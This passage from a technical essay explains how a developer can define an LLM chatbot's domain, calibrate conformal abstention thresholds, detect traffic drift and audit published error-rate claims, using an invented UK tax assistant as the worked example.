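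The result depends on what people ask as well as on the classifier's accuracy. If tax made up only 10 percent of the questions, the same classifier would let in 4.5 other questions for every 9.5 about tax. Nearly a third of the answered questions would be out of scope, and the overall error rate would be 22.9 percent.

The developer can avoid the gap between the list and the classifier by defining the domain as whatever the classifier admits. Anyone with access to the classifier can then tell exactly whether a question is in the domain. Unlike a curated set of tax questions, a calibration set drawn at random from admitted questions contains the 7.3 percent of strays in the right proportion, so the threshold accounts for them. Readers will still want the list of topics, which the developer should publish with the classifier's two error rates.

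Some users will reword refused questions to get past the boundary. A person whose medical question gets a refusal may add a sentence about tax relief on prescriptions and send it again. Suppose everyone with an out-of-scope question tries up to four wordings, and each wording has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through. Then 18.5 percent of these questions eventually reach the chatbot, and the error rate over all answers rises to about 19 percent. Real attempts may succeed more often, because people learn from each refusal and share what works.

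Attempts to pass the filter by rewording questions also break exchangeability, because users are reacting to the system. Weather, which is part of a vehicle's operating domain, does not react to the vehicle in this way. If the developer calibrated before users learned to pass the filter, the calibration set contains too few reworded questions.

### Traffic like that of a dated period

A developer can define the domain statistically instead of listing topics, for example as "questions like those sent to this chatbot in November 2026". This suits a general chatbot because it doesn't exclude any topic. Unlike a list, it also specifies how common each kind of question is. For November itself, a question's timestamp shows whether it belongs to the domain.

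The word "like" is difficult to apply because resemblance to November's traffic is a property of the whole stream, so nobody can judge it from one January question. A single question about skiing doesn't show that the traffic has changed, but ten times as many skiing questions as in November might.

The developer therefore has to compare groups of questions. Suppose the system abstained on 20 percent of 10,000 questions in November and on 26 percent of 10,000 in January. By chance alone, the two figures would rarely differ by more than about 1 percentage point, so either the questions or the system has changed. This comparison needs no labels, but it can miss a change that matters, because a model may remain just as confident in an answer after it has gone out of date.

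A domain definition of this kind probably won't stay accurate for long, since Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT's misbehaviour changed from week to week. Error rates on common factual questions may be steadier, but a developer would need evidence from several months before extending a claim beyond a few weeks.

### Closeness to the calibration set

Another way to define the domain is to test each question as it arrives. Selective conformal uncertainty (SConU) checks whether the model's uncertainty about a new question would be unusual for the calibration set.

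The check uses the same ranking argument as the threshold. Suppose a calibration set has 999 questions, each with an uncertainty score, and 19 of them score at least as high as the new question. The new question's p-value is (19 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.02. If the system declines questions with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it declines this one. When a question comes from the same source as the calibration set, the chance of declining it by mistake is at most 5 percent, on average over calibration sets.

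There is no matching limit on how many questions from elsewhere pass. The test catches only what its score measures, so if a model is confident and wrong about a new tax rule, its uncertainty looks ordinary and the question counts as inside the domain. The test is still closer to what Ryan and McDermid ask for than a list of topics is, because it relies on the model's response rather than a human idea of what is difficult.

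The test also can't detect a change in the mix of questions by checking them one at a time. If law questions became four times as common, each one could still closely resemble a law question in the calibration set and pass.

Declining unusual questions also means that the questions the system answers no longer match the original source. The developer therefore has to apply the same test for unusualness to the calibration questions before setting the threshold.

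This test and the dated period work better together. The test detects single questions that are unlike anything in the calibration set, and regularly comparing many questions detects a change in the mix. If a classifier screens incoming questions, a developer can then define the domain as the questions admitted to a named product during a named period, which people can check. This is narrower than a vehicle's operating domain because it relies on a record of past use and expires.

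### A model claim

Here is how the developer of an invented tax assistant could word such a claim:

> No more than 10 percent of the factual answers that our tax assistant gives between 1 February and 31 March 2027 will contain a false statement. The claim covers questions in English from personal accounts in the UK that version 4 of our topic filter admits. It does not cover messages with attachments, temporary chats or people who have opted out of data use. We set the threshold in January using 1,000 answers to questions drawn at random from the same kind of traffic, aiming for 8 percent. The claim applies to model version 3.1 with web search, system prompt 12, a temperature of 0.7 and 16-bit precision. Two tax advisers check each sampled answer against official guidance, and count a statement as false if they can't confirm it. We will audit 300 answers from February and publish the result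 by 15 March. The claim ends early if we change the model, its settings or the filter.

The developer aims for 8 percent to allow for an unlucky calibration set. With a target of 10 percent, roughly half of randomly drawn calibration sets would give a threshold whose true error rate is above 10 percent. With a target of 8 percent and 1,000 calibration answers, only about 1 percent of sets would, as long as the traffic and the system stay the same.

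"Factual answers" here means answers that reach the user with at least one factual statement, so an answer the filter has emptied doesn't count as a success. If the filter empties 100 of 1,000 answers and another 80 contain a false statement, the error rate is 8 percent across all 1,000 but 8.9 percent across the 900 that still make a factual statement. The developer should also publish how many answers the filter emptied.

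Because the claim states its exclusions, the developer doesn't have to bound errors in traffic that nobody is allowed to sample. Users whose traffic is excluded should be told. For example, someone who opens a temporary chat could get a short notice that the accuracy figure doesn't apply there.

The claim's end date depends on the subject. The British tax year begins on 6 April, when many rates and allowances can change, so a claim about tax questions that ran into the summer would cover questions whose correct answers had changed since January. A claim about a history tutor could probably cover a longer period.

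Shorter versions of the claim are likely to mislead. "Our model is 90 percent accurate, guaranteed" leaves out whose questions, which answers and which settings the figure covers. For a web page with little room, "in an audit of 300 answers from February, 8 percent contained an error" is short and much harder to misread.

### Auditing answered traffic

To check the claim, the developer draws 300 answers at random from all the February answers the claim covers, and the advisers label them. If they find errors in 24, the measured error rate is 8 percent, which looks well below the limit.

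The exact binomial limit shows how high the true rate could still be. It is the rate p at which a sample of 300 would contain 24 or fewer errors only 5 percent of the time:

P(X ≤ 24) = 0.05, where X follows a Binomial(300, p) distribution

The solution is p = 11.1 percent, so the audit doesn't establish the 10 percent claim at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were exactly 10 percent, a sample of this size would contain 24 or fewer errors about 14 percent of the time. The audit would have supported the claim if the advisers had found 21 or fewer errors.

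The audit doesn't show that the claim is false either. The developer can report the measured error rate of 8 percent with its upper limit of 11.1 percent, or plan a larger audit. With 80 errors in 1,000 answers, the upper limit would be 9.6 percent. If the system's true error rate is 8 percent, the chance that an audit supports a 10 percent claim is about 30 percent with 300 answers and about 70 percent with 1,000.

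The developer has to choose the sample size in advance. If they keep adding answers until the limit drops below 10 percent, they will sometimes succeed by luck, even when the true rate is above 10 percent.

This calculation does not depend on how closely the calibration set resembles traffic. It requires a random sample of the answers the claim covers, and correct labels. If the advisers miss errors, the limit will be too low. Outside auditors could draw and label the sample themselves, as Utah's agreement allows for acne prescriptions.

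An audit describes only the weeks it sampled. To apply a February audit to March, the developer has to assume that questions and answers didn't change much, or audit again. Utah's monthly review of a tenth of prescriptions is a continuing audit. Feakins and colleagues would expect one because they want a safety case to stay open after release.

### What the curated bound adds once an audit is possible

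Suppose the developer also has a conformal bound of 10 percent from a curated set of tax questions. Combining this bound with the audit doesn't lower the 11.1 percent limit. It could do so only if the developer knew how closely the error rate on curated questions follows the rate on users' questions, and measuring that would take labelled answers from users.

The curated set is still useful for choosing a threshold before the audit. A new product needs a threshold on its first day, when it has no traffic, and a set of difficult tax questions probably gives a better starting point than a guess. An audit can't replace this step because it measures the error rate at a threshold that someone has already chosen.

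After the first audit, the developer can use its labels to choose the next threshold, as long as the system recorded a confidence score for each answer. The labels are enough to evaluate a stricter threshold but not a more lenient one, because the advisers never saw the claims that the filter deleted. To evaluate a more lenient threshold, the developer would have to keep the unfiltered answers and have the advisers label those too.

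Curated questions also help where an audit has few cases. If 5 percent of the tax assistant's questions are about inheritance, an audit of 300 answers will contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 answers are correct, the upper limit on the error rate for inheritance is 18 percent. A curated set with 500 inheritance questions could reveal a serious weakness that the audit would probably miss. Oversampling inheritance questions from the logs would be better, because the result would apply to the questions that users ask.

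Developers can run the same curated questions on every new version of a model, which makes a sudden loss of accuracy easy to spot before release. The questions don't have to represent anyone's traffic for that purpose. The developer should publish the result as a score on a named set of questions, and use the phrase "error rate for our users" only for the audit's results.
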